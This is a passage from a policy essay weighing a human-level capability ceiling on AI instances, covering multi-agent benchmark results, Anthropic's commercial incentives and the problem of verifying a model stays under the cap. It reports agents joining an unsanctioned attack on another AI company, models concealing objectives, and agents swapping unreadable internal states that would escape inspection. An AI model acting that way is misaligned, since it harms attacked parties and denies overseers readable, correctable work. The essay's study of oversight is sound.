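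The index gap overstates the commercial loss, though. It compares single models, and a capped developer could still make its instances cheaper and faster, give them better tools and organise them better. On many tasks, extra ability also stops helping at some point. A model that already sorts invoices without mistakes is worth no less to its users when a rival gains 14 points. The commercial loss therefore depends on how far using more instances can make up for each one being weaker.

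### Trading ability for numbers: some arithmetic

The numbers in this part are illustrations, chosen to show how the trade works. As in the earlier example of 100 tries at a math problem, assume independent attempts and a reliable checker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For small p, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts.

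| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for about 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 60 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

If a capped instance succeeds 5% of the time and a rival's succeeds 50% of the time, the capped developer needs about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, while the rival needs five. If both instances cost the same to run, the capped developer needs twelve times the computing, which is a tax of 1,100% in Leike's terms. But a capped model could be much smaller, and if it cost a twelfth as much per attempt, there would be no tax.

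The tax on any one problem also stops growing eventually. Once the rival's instance succeeds 95% of the time on its first try, further improvement barely helps it, and the capped developer needs 60 attempts to the rival's one. The overall gap keeps widening because rivals move on to harder problems, where a capped instance's chance per attempt might be 0.01% or zero. At 0.01%, the 30,000 attempts needed may still be worth paying for to find a new drug, but probably not to prepare a tax return.

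How the attempts are checked matters as much as their price. Automatic tests can check 30,000 candidate programs cheaply. Making candidate molecules and testing them on living cells would probably cost far more than running the instances that proposed them. For a business strategy or a philosophical argument, nobody has a reliable way to pick the best of 60 attempts.

Independence is the other weak assumption, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. If an instance has a 10% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and no chance on the rest, its average chance is 5%. Sixty attempts at each problem would then solve about 50% of the set, instead of the 95% expected if every attempt had an independent 5% chance. Even a million attempts would not solve the other half.

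Real systems show some of this overlap. In Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 difficult questions twice, once as a single agent and once as a sequence of agents passing on their results. The single agent missed 786 questions and the sequence missed 838. They missed 714 of the same questions, compared with about 560 if their failures had been unrelated. Even a perfect checker choosing between the two answers would have raised accuracy only from the single agent's 33% to 39%.

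The calculation is different when each step of a job depends on the ones before it. An instance that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step job correctly. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. A rival whose instances make a tenth as many mistakes would complete more than twice as many of these jobs correctly, even though their accuracy on each step is only 0.9 percentage points higher.

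Adding instances does not by itself raise the 37% success rate, because each step is just as unreliable when the chain is split among a hundred of them. They help only if they catch mistakes before later steps build on them. Suppose a second instance checks each step, detects nine errors in ten and never rejects good work, and the group redoes whatever it rejects. The error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so the capped group also reaches 90%. If a check costs as much as a step, the tax is about 100%.

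For a 100-step job, a developer could instead run the whole job seven times and check only the final results, which gives a 96% chance that at least one run is correct. But if a job has 1,000 steps and each step has a 99% chance of being correct, only about one run in 23,000 would be correct. Long projects therefore need checking along the way, by a checker that can recognise a bad step.

### What happens when agents work in groups

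Groups of agents often beat single agents partly because they use more computing. The usual example is Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent research system. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's view that much of the apparent advantage of such systems comes from the extra computing, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic's report that agents consume 15 times more tokens. A developer that caps its instances could buy the same advantage, but so could its rivals. Comparisons at equal computing budgets are more useful here because they show what organising agents into a group adds.

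Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran the largest of these. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. The agents worked alone or in one of four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked separately and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In centralised groups, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised groups, agents debated with each other. Hybrid groups had both a lead agent and some direct discussion. All the designs used the same prompts and tools, and single agents got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone.

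The groups' results depended heavily on the task. The last two columns below give the change relative to a single agent.

| Benchmark | Work tested | Single agent's success | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
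| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Overall, groups did 0.3% worse on average than single agents. The software and command-line results are the least certain, because each combination ran on only 20 tasks.

Logs from the two extremes show why their results differed so much. In the financial work, one agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, a third looked at operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of room to cover them in depth. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an item in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. A centralised group would assign one agent to research the recipe and another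 to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so it spent most of its effort on messages about a job that didn't need to be divided.

Of these experiments, the financial ones also come closest to testing whether more instances can make up for less ability. Google's models averaged 28% alone and 74% in centralised groups, well above the 46.5% that OpenAI's models averaged alone. But OpenAI's models also improved in groups, to 79%, so grouping narrowed the gap between the two companies from 18.5 percentage points to five. Anthropic's models also scored 28% alone but reached only 63.6% in groups, about 15 points behind OpenAI's. On work that divides well, then, a capped developer might be able to close much of the gap by using groups, but it should not count on closing all of it, because its rivals can use them too.

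Groups of agents cost much more to run than single agents. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, against 27.7 for a centralised group and 44.3 for a hybrid one. Per token, single agents produced 3.1 times as many successes as centralised groups and 5 times as many as hybrid ones. These ratios need some caution because Kim and colleagues also describe total reasoning tokens as matched. Centralised groups and single agents succeeded about equally often overall (46.3% and 46.6%), so the first ratio implies that the groups used about three times as many tokens. Taken at face value, that is a tax of roughly 210% for equal performance. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

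Additional agents mostly stopped helping when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and the statistical evidence for it weakens once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. However, it correctly predicted the pattern in 94% of the model and benchmark pairs for software and command-line work. The threshold would be partly good news for a developer with a ceiling, because groups would help most on tasks where a capped instance is weak, as long as those tasks can be divided.

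Checking helped less than the chain example assumed. Designs in which agents checked each other's work cut factual errors by 22.7% on average, and by 31.4% in finance, where numbers are easy to verify. If a 22.7% cut applied to every step of the 100-step job, success would rise from 37% to 46%, still far below 90%. Better checkers are possible, especially where software can do the testing, but having copies of the same model read each other's work doesn't seem to be enough.

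Tran and Kiela's experiments in April 2026 were less favourable to groups. They tested a single agent and five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same limit on thinking tokens (tokens spent on reasoning before the answer). With 1,000 tokens, single agents averaged 41.8% correct and the best kind of group 38.8%. With 10,000, the averages were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Groups did better only with 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning.

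They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents derive from C and pass to each other. Write I(Y; C) for how much C reveals about Y. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

because a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as any group that works from the messages.

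This applies only if the single agent makes full use of its context, and real models often don't. When Tran and Kiela randomly replaced 30% of the context with other words, the single agent still did better. At 70%, a sequence of agents did better, presumably because working in stages helped filter out the noise. They tested text questions without tools, so their results have little bearing on jobs such as searching thousands of documents at once.

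An uncapped rival may also be able to get the benefits of specialisation without a group of agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) replaces specialised agents with one agent that picks from a library of skills. The single agent comes close to the group's performance, uses far fewer tokens and finishes sooner. Its choices deteriorate sharply once the library holds too many similar skills, though sorting the skills into a hierarchy helps. A ceiling would probably restrict this approach, because an instance that switches between a chemist's and a statistician's skills still has to be good at both.

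None of these experiments compares a large group of capped instances with a group of stronger ones, and they are also small. Kim and colleagues tried at most nine agents and found that the number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, to an extrapolated 157 turns for a group of ten. If that trend held, a thousand instances in constant discussion would need too many turns to be practical. The Stanford system could use more than 37,000 agents because most of them could work on separate clinical trials with little communication.

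### Which work would bear the tax

The ceiling costs its developer nothing where a capped instance already does the job well, as it does for a lot of routine office work. The cost stays low for work that splits into separate pieces, each within a professional's ability, if good results are easy to tell from bad. Examples include reading ten thousand company filings, searching for bugs in software that has good tests, and proposing molecules that an accurate simulation can screen.

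The ceiling puts its developer at a large disadvantage in long chains of dependent decisions, such as redesigning a large piece of software or planning a military campaign, because small differences in reliability multiply and mistakes are hard to spot until the end. Work that uses many tools also seems to suffer, because coordinating takes effort that each agent needs for handling the tools, although the evidence for this comes from few benchmarks. The disadvantage is also large when customers need quick answers, since a group of agents that takes four times as many turns can keep them waiting even if the extra tokens are cheap.

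For some problems, no amount of organisation would help. If a proof depends on an idea that no skilled professional would have, a group of instances capped at that level must reach it through many smaller steps, if it can reach it at all. Human scientists often do this, but it takes them decades, and a rival's stronger instance might have the idea in an afternoon.

A developer can tolerate a much higher tax on work it doesn't sell. Leike's example is using AI to do alignment research. If that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%, which a company might well accept. He thought even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable in some cases. So a developer could sell uncapped instances but apply the human-level cap to those doing its safety research, where trusting them matters a great deal. That would be a much smaller commitment than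 capping every instance, and probably much easier to get.

### What the developer gets for it

The ceiling puts its developer at a disadvantage, but it gives people instances they can test and understand, which should make it harder for a single instance to deceive its examiners or escape on its own. It does less to prevent dangers that come from many instances acting together. A METR investigation reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an unsanctioned attack on another AI company in July 2026.

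Amodei fears that a later swarm with similar motives and greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage. A ceiling would prevent any member from becoming a better hacker than a skilled professional, but it wouldn't limit the number of members or how well they coordinate. Worse, a capped developer makes up for weaker instances by running more of them and having them cooperate more closely. The more it offsets its competitive disadvantage this way, the more it depends on large groups, whose behaviour is hard to infer from tests of one member. Amodei himself wants to slow progress, which is a different policy. He argues that another year or two before models reach critical levels would allow a lot of work on alignment, and some of that work could be on groups.

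The most efficient way to organise a group of agents might also be the least safe. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid much of the overhead of communicating in words by sharing their internal states directly. This would strongly tempt a capped developer, since communication makes up so much of the burden the ceiling places on it. But a group linked this way should count as a single instance, which would probably exceed the ceiling, so the developer would have to keep using slower, readable messages.

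Some ways of overseeing groups seem to put a developer at much less of a disadvantage. In a centralised group, every result passes through a lead agent, which gives people a natural place to inspect the work. In Kim and colleagues' tests, centralised groups succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% for groups whose agents debated among themselves, and both kinds took about the same number of turns. A developer already using groups could therefore choose the kind that is easier to inspect and lose very little.

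## Judging whether one developer would adopt the ceiling alone

A company considering a cap on its own instances has to weigh what it would lose against what its customers, investors and employees want. Most of the recent evidence concerns Anthropic, which had to describe its business in detail before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic is among the most outspoken companies warning about AI and has restrained itself several times, so it is close to a best case for voluntary restraint. If it would not adopt a human-level ceiling alone, a developer that worries less about the risks probably wouldn't either.

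### Customers

Businesses that build on AI models tend to stay with their supplier but want its newest model. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed such businesses for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had changed nothing and 11% had switched supplier. A developer that capped its instances would therefore probably keep most of its customers at first. But the two-thirds who upgrade would get only cheaper, faster or better organised versions of what they already had, and at some point a rival's model would be good enough to justify switching.

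PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them had contracts worth over $1 million a year. Its cautious estimate of net revenue retention was 140%, meaning that customers who together spent $100 one year would spend $140 the next, counting those who left as spending nothing. Part of that growth could continue under a ceiling, because a bank that likes its coding agents can rent more of them. The rest probably depends on models becoming able to do new jobs, and the ceiling would rule out any job that requires an instance with more than professional skill.

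Falling slightly behind for a few months seems survivable. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. Its revenue still grew 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considered this a slowdown, but weaker models may not fully explain it, since he also mentions problems over data retention and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. A supplier in a market growing this fast can trail a little without shrinking, but a capped developer would fall further behind every quarter.

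Other customers mainly want to spend less. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's account of a client who accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and that some open-source models were as good. If he is right, there is plenty of demand for instances weaker than the best. But a capped developer would compete for that demand with open-weight models, which any hosting company can run and sell for little more than the cost of the computing. So far the threat has been smaller than Rogers suggests, at least in Menlo's survey, where open-source models' share of AI work fell from 19% to 13% in the first half of 2025.

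On the day the shares began trading, Amodei said that most products compete on price but AI competes on quality, and that the most advanced models would capture most of the value, as 정 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 "AI 개발·배포 속도 조절하면서 성공하겠다"*, a Korean news article. He had shares to sell and may be wrong, but a chief executive who believes this will expect a company that sells only capped instances to get the least profitable part of the business.

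### Investors

Anthropic's outside shareholders could not vote out a board that chose to hold models back. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before a first sale of shares to the American public, describes who holds control. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance its shareholders' financial interests with those of the people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

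Anthropic has also told investors that it may do so. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) reports that a team studies before each release whether the model could help cyberattackers, and that the company may then delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Some investors may pay less for the shares as a result. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public-benefit status alone could have this effect.

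Sharma, who advises on AI standards, proposes that boards test such promises by asking the finance chief to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic would probably pass this test. Its quarterly revenue would reach about $24.4 billion if it grew another 45% in the next quarter. Even a delay that stopped all growth for those three months would reduce that by about $7.6 billion, and Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion.

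A ceiling would not expire after 90 days, though. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing, six times the cash it holds, so most of the money has to come from future revenue. A capped developer could still use this hardware to run more instances, but it would need customers willing to pay enough for them, and improvements in open-weight models would push down the price it could charge.

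Mowshowitz also reads the filing as an admission that Anthropic will not pace frontier development alone, apart from accepting embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access). He takes the core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A month later the company announced the delays described below, which showed it was somewhat more willing to act alone than he expected. But a company that has told shareholders it must keep improving its models or lose would find it very hard to explain a decision to stop.

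### Staff and the company's own research

Employees have mostly pushed for more caution. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics replied that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The signatories might answer that slowing down together differs from one company slowing down while the rest continue, but that answer also implies they were not asking for a unilateral ceiling.

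Staff could push a developer both toward a ceiling and away from one. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned in September, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The State of AI reports his view that the safety work at Anthropic is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of its market debut. A company that depends on recruiting people like Coxon has a commercial reason to show restraint. But it also employs many people who joined to build the most capable models, and some of them would presumably leave under a ceiling for a company that was still building them.

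The strongest internal pressure against a cap is that AI speeds up the developer's own research. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code Anthropic added to its internal repositories, up from single digits before early 2025, according to a summary by Fudan University. Engineers were adding about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, and a capped instance could presumably have written much of this code too. Still, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A developer that capped its instances would miss part of this speedup. The day before Anthropic announced its delays, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains.

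Internal research is also where a ceiling would be most valuable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure its models' alignment as they get better at concealing their objectives. So the instances a company has most reason to keep within human understanding are the ones it would lose most by weakening. Exempting internal research would make the ceiling much easier for a company to accept, but would remove most of its value.

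### Promises that gave way to competition

Anthropic has tried something like a self-imposed limit before. People who followed the company in its early years understood that it did not intend to meaningfully advance the capabilities frontier with its releases, and at first it acted that way. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT (November 2022) and taken a large lead with the public.

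Anthropic no longer held this intention by mid-2024. When an outsider asked, the company said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it at release. Outsiders argued over whether the company had broken a promise and what "meaningfully" had meant. A ceiling defined as loosely as "about human level" would lead to the same argument.

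Later promises were written down, but they came to include exceptions that depend on what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

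Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for developing and releasing more dangerous models, originally excluded other companies' language models from the baseline against which it measured risk. Anthropic said this was to avoid a race to the bottom, since a catastrophic risk from another company's model did not make the same risk acceptable from its own. The current policy allows the comparison. Sharma explains that Anthropic may go ahead by arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose, although the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a report that relies heavily on this argument. The 2026 policy also commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but this commitment applies only while Anthropic has a lead over its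 competitors.

These clauses are sensible because withholding a system that helps people build weapons protects the public very little if a rival already sells an equally capable one, and the cautious company loses influence. But a clause of this kind would void a human-level ceiling on the day the ceiling took effect, because rivals already run instances that exceed skilled professionals at mathematics and some engineering.

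### Limits that companies did accept

Anthropic's most expensive act of restraint concerned how customers may use its models. It rejected the US government's demand to use them for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic was still fighting the designation when it filed to go public, and it warned investors that the dispute could drive away other customers. It had held its position for eight months. Better models from OpenAI or Google would not make this refusal any more expensive, which is probably part of why it lasted.

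Restrictions on access have been shorter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors, only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had such a model. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without similar safeguards. A week later, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) the general release of a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

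General customers had therefore waited about two months. Anthropic had replaced a restriction on who could use the model with restrictions on what they could do with it, so this wasn't simply a broken promise. But the model was as capable as before, and Anthropic could use it internally throughout. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article about who has authority to halt development at a public company, distinguishes withdrawing the last model from pausing work on the next one. It reports that on 12 June the federal government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models, and that from outside this looked much like a voluntary pause. Whether ordered or voluntary, withdrawing a model leaves the developer free to keep building a stronger one.

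The Chinese company Moonshot made the model itself less capable by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made in one dangerous skill. Because Moonshot later published the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or stop others from training the missing knowledge back in.

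Moonshot's case is the closest of these to the narrow ceiling discussed earlier, which would limit only abilities that could help a system escape human control. It shows that a company under competitive pressure will sometimes weaken a model on purpose. But Moonshot didn't set a level that its next model must stay below, and a score of 81% is not low.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced several limits on its development. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*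 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, and that some launches slipped.

These steps required sacrifices from Anthropic, which had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

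Both delays would probably slow AI progress very little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled them, and Lifland (2026) reports the medians of its very uncertain estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

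The second figure is about 5–7% of the delay, probably because Anthropic did not stop its other research. The training run that starts in January can use whatever its researchers discover in the meantime. Slowing progress was not the delay's main purpose, however. Amodei says the extra time also helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes are useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date.

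The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the 14 days fall well short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require, and presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors to keep releasing models. Yet investors did not seem upset. The shares, which had dipped below their initial price of $83 the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement.

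The share price shows at most that a large AI company can announce a brief, voluntary delay without its shares collapsing, which does not mean that shareholders would welcome a ceiling. In the same essay, Amodei was also asking Congress to impose limits on Anthropic's rivals. Nolan reports that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption with AI. The company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them would have had a reason to buy unrelated to restraint.

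Amodei describes Anthropic's limits as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Safety and security teams may also use a new model during the 14 days.

*Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) quotes an interview in which Amodei compared AI development to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and suggested driving at 90. That would still be 50% faster than before, whereas a human-level ceiling would stop the ability of each instance from rising at all.

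### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that one company's restraint can matter even if its direct effect is small, because a developer can use market forces to spread good practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

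The argument requires Anthropic to stay near the front. Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, although it works to some extent for others. He admits that leading also accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this tradeoff, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to follow its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy induces rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so better practices do not make up for reaching it sooner. And if a company can also improve others' practices from second place, as Amodei concedes, Anthropic has less need to lead. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story, but he notes that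 candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whatever practice they think it wants to hear, and give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits. As for the revenue given up, he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite the near-term cost and sometimes doesn't.

Amodei is probably right about practices that rivals can copy without giving up much. A company that lets in outside evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it can still sell the same models. If enough good engineers prefer an employer that does this, rivals benefit from copying it. However, his evidence is his own account of conversations with recruits, and he doesn't say how many practices spread or which companies adopted them.

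A ceiling is much harder to spread this way. To match it, a rival would have to withdraw or weaken its best products, and would need to gain a great many recruits to make up for that. Mowshowitz's objection applies less to a capped company, which would no longer be racing to build the most capable single mind. Such a company would therefore set a better example than Anthropic does now, but it would probably have less influence, because its models would fall behind and engineers and customers pay most attention to the leaders.

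A company that capped its instances could still show that a collective of understandable instances can find drugs or write software almost as well as an uncapped system. Rivals would then learn that a ceiling reduces performance less than they had feared. This is the best argument for one developer going first, but the company would have to choose work that divides well among instances, and its customers and investors would have to wait long enough to see the result.

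### How long one company could hold out

A general ceiling would put a developer at a growing competitive disadvantage, while each limit that companies have already accepted has something that keeps the disadvantage small. A refusal to build autonomous weapons affects only a few customers. Moonshot gave up only part of one skill. A pretraining delay ends in January if the company is satisfied by then, and customers never see a 14-day wait before internal use.

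A developer's lead gives a rough idea of how long it could keep the ceiling before rivals caught up. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a six-week delay is worth about 1.6 points. If the best companies are about three months apart, a leader that stopped improving its instances would be matched by its nearest rival after three months and by the best open-weight models about a month later. The capped company would then have to compete on better organisation, lower prices and trust. Some customers pay for trust, but a hospital that wanted instances it could understand could presumably also get weaker, well-tested ones from an uncapped developer.

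A company that foresaw this temptation could try to bind itself by writing the ceiling into its charter or giving an independent body the power to enforce it. Anthropic's trust is one of the most developed attempts at this, and it shows how difficult it is. Under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final judgement on whether risk assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. Mowshowitz notes that the founders, together with employees, can overrule the trust. Sharma adds that outside shareholders who sue to enforce the trust's terms must hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's first-day value of $1.75 trillion, such a stake would probably cost more than $100 billion.

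Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A human-level ceiling is milder than a full stop, but it would last indefinitely. A company that has so far agreed to wait 14 days is far from accepting an indefinite ceiling alone. One developer might plausibly cap a few dangerous skills, or sell capped instances alongside its stronger ones. If it keeps the stronger ones for its own research, the public gets little of the protection that a ceiling is supposed to provide.

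## Checking that a model stays under the ceiling

A developer that accepts the ceiling also has to convince outsiders that its model stays under it, and compliance is much harder to prove than a breach. If an instance rewrites a bank's payment software better than skilled programmers can, the model is over the ceiling. If it fails, the inspector knows only that it failed with those instructions, tools and computing time. To clear the model, the inspector would have to show that no prompt, tool, longer computing time or further training could lift an instance above the ceiling, and there are too many possibilities to test them all.

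Evaluators rely on elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Their best result is only a minimum estimate of its ability, because someone may later find a better method.

### How much elicitation can add

An inspector testing a coding model would normally start with the easiest improvements: clearer instructions, permission to run code and read the error messages, and software that tracks what the model has already tried. In early 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* estimated how much such improvements would raise scores. It forecast that by January 2026 agents with a simple setup would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and agents with the best setups would solve 87%. On Cybench, which tests hacking, the forecasts were 55% and 66%.

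The percentages are now out of date, but Apollo Research's forecast dates show how much sooner a model can reach a given score with better elicitation. Apollo expected the best setups to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and simple ones to reach it in January 2028, 22 months later. For Cybench the gap was six months. Apollo thought this gap was probably smaller because people had put less work into that benchmark, so a small known gain from elicitation may only mean that few people have looked for a larger one.

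The next step is to allow more computing time. Longer thinking sometimes adds very little: in Tran and Kiela's experiments, giving single agents ten times as many thinking tokens raised their accuracy by less than one percentage point. Repeated tries can matter more. METR's GPT-5 agent, as mentioned earlier, always solved about a third of one set of tasks, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, and a reliable checker picks out correct answers. With k tries per task, its overall success rate is

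1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^k).

That gives 50% with one try, 58% with two, 62.5% with three and 66% with six. If the ceiling were 60% on these tasks, the same weights would be under it with two tries and over it with three. The developer could limit its own product to two tries, but a customer can ask again. An inspector therefore has to test the setups customers could build as well as the one the developer sells.

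Further training can add the most to a model's capability. In Kaplan's comparison, o1 and o3 scored 15.5 and 22 points above GPT-4o on Anthropic's index, though all three models had almost the same pretraining loss. If Anthropic's points are about the same size as Epoch AI's, those gains equal roughly 12 and 18 months of recent frontier progress. The three models may also differ in other ways. An inspector couldn't afford a training programme on that scale, but the developer can, so a model that passes today might fail after one more training run.

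These steps also interact, so testing each improvement separately can miss the strongest combination. For example, a model trained to reason at length benefits more from extra computing time. Five prompts, five sets of tools, four time limits and three kinds of further training make 300 combinations. A METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so testing them all one after another would take at least 300 weeks, or nearly six years. Evaluators instead look for the most promising combinations and stop when they run out of time or money. A certificate of compliance would therefore have to state what the evaluators tried, and it would lapse when the developer retrained the model or when somebody published a much better way of using it.

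### Measurement error and the safety margin

Suppose a regulator sets the ceiling at 150 on a capability index, test scores are uncertain by 6 points either way, and the best models gain 15 points a year. The uncertainty then equals

6 ÷ 15 × 12 = 4.8 months,

or about five months of frontier progress, in each direction.

An error of six points is a little pessimistic for benchmark scores alone. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so the true score might be as much as 2.5 points lower or 4.4 points higher. But such an interval presumably doesn't account for better elicitation, which would raise the true score.

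How much the error matters depends on who has to prove what.

| Measured score | Plausible true score | If the developer must prove compliance | If the regulator must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 137–149 | allowed | allowed |
| 149 | 143–155 | stopped | allowed |
| 155 | 149–161 | stopped | allowed |
| 157 | 151–163 | stopped | stopped |

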